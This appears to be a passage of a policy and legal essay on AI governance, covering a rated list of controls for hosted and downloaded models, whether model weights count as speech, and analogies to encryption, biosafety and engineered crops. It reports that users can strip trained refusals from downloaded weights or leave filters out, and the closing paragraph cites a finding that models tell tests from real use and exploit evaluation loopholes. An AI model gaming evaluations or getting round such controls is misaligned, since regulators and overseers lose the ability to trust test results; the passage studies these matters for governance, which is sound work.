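Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they are in use. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. The ratings cover models hosted by large companies, not those people run on their own computers. The table lists six of the controls and adds what happens when someone downloads the model's weights.

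| Control | Hosted service | Downloaded model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying customers and tracing requests | Provider requires an account and keeps logs | No account or logs |
| Counting and limiting use | Provider meters every request | User's hardware is the only limit |
| Filtering answers | Provider runs a filter outside the model | User can leave the filter out |
| Refusals that the developer trained into the model | Work, though users sometimes get around them | User can remove them with further training |
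| Blocking certain countries | Provider can refuse requests | Only the licence terms forbid use |
| Shutting the model down | Provider can cut off access | Nobody else can stop it |

Some controls remain when a person runs a downloaded model on rented computers, because the cloud company can identify the customer and end the contract. But the company may not know which model the customer is running, and a small model can run without cloud services.

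Ansari's count of 15 shows that the technology exists, but not that a regulator could rely on it. Companies built these tools for billing, security and customer service, and a regulator would have to trust the provider's own records. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate if the provider is a capable state that wants to cheat. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

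Hosted AI services resemble banks more than encryption software. Ansari draws lessons from the monitoring of financial transactions, where governments make banks identify their customers and keep records. The comparison fails if customers can easily do without the hosted service, as they can when a downloaded model meets their needs.

### Are model weights speech?

American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects publishing model weights. *Bernstein* and *Junger* concerned encryption source code. The only US export control on weights exempted published ones, and the Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded it without ever enforcing it, so publishers had no reason to sue over it.

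Supporters of protection start from the reasoning in those two cases, that programmers use code to exchange ideas. Researchers likewise publish weights so that others can check their results, study how a model works and build on it. Weights are also information, and when the Supreme Court struck down limits on the sale of pharmacy records in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it said that creating and sharing information is speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that people have a right to receive what AI models produce and to use the models to create their own speech. If so, restricting weights is somewhat like restricting printing presses.

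Alan Rozenshtein took the other side in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). People write and read source code, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights and learn what its developer meant to say, so on this view weights are closer to a machine part than to a book. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida similarly declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Rozenshtein's argument is weaker for researchers who examine weights to learn how models work, though few people who download a model do this.

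The answer may matter less than both sides suggest. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A court that followed this approach would apply the intermediate test from the TikTok case, which requires a rule to further an important interest.

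Foreign availability would then matter legally as well as practically. The government could hardly show that a ban on publishing a model protected national security if anyone could download a better one from China. It would have a stronger case if the model were well ahead of every published one. A licensing system would also face the objections that the *Bernstein* panel raised to the encryption rules.

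### Do the historical analogies hold?

Jade Leung's *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis, looks for precedents in aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography because each, like AI, mattered to national security and had many commercial uses. But the thesis treats AI as a single technology, and the features that made encryption hard to control apply to only some parts of AI.

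Opponents of AI controls often cite encryption to argue that a government can't contain knowledge that foreigners also have, and that trying to do so hurts its own companies. In 2026, for example, after the NSA requested a pause in AI companies' cryptography research, Christopher Soghoian predicted that the pause would fail because foreign companies would do the work instead. The argument is strong for published model weights but weaker for unreleased models, whose weights only the developers have so far. It fails for chips, which nobody can copy over the internet.

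Encryption also mostly protects the people who use it, so its spread made ordinary communication safer. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned against assuming that openness helps defenders of AI systems as it often does in computer security. When a researcher reveals a software flaw, the maker can usually fix it, but society has no comparable fix for a tool that helps people deceive one another. They wrote before AI models were good at hacking, which exploits flaws that can be fixed. The Firefox test still supports their caution, because the attacks exploited the delay between publishing a fix and installing it.

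In 2023, Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Both systems require stricter precautions as the danger grows. But biosafety levels mostly apply to organisms whose effects scientists already know, while developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A laboratory can also keep an organism inside a building, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights to a hard drive and run the model on chips elsewhere.

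The dispute over engineered crops is a closer parallel. A training threshold is a form of process-based regulation, because it depends on how a developer made a model rather than what the model can do. It can therefore treat similar models differently, much as USDA did with Scotts' two weedkiller-tolerant grasses. Ansari describes several proposals for product-based rules, which would test each model's abilities instead. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so regulators can't rely on a test result as they could on a field trial of a crop.
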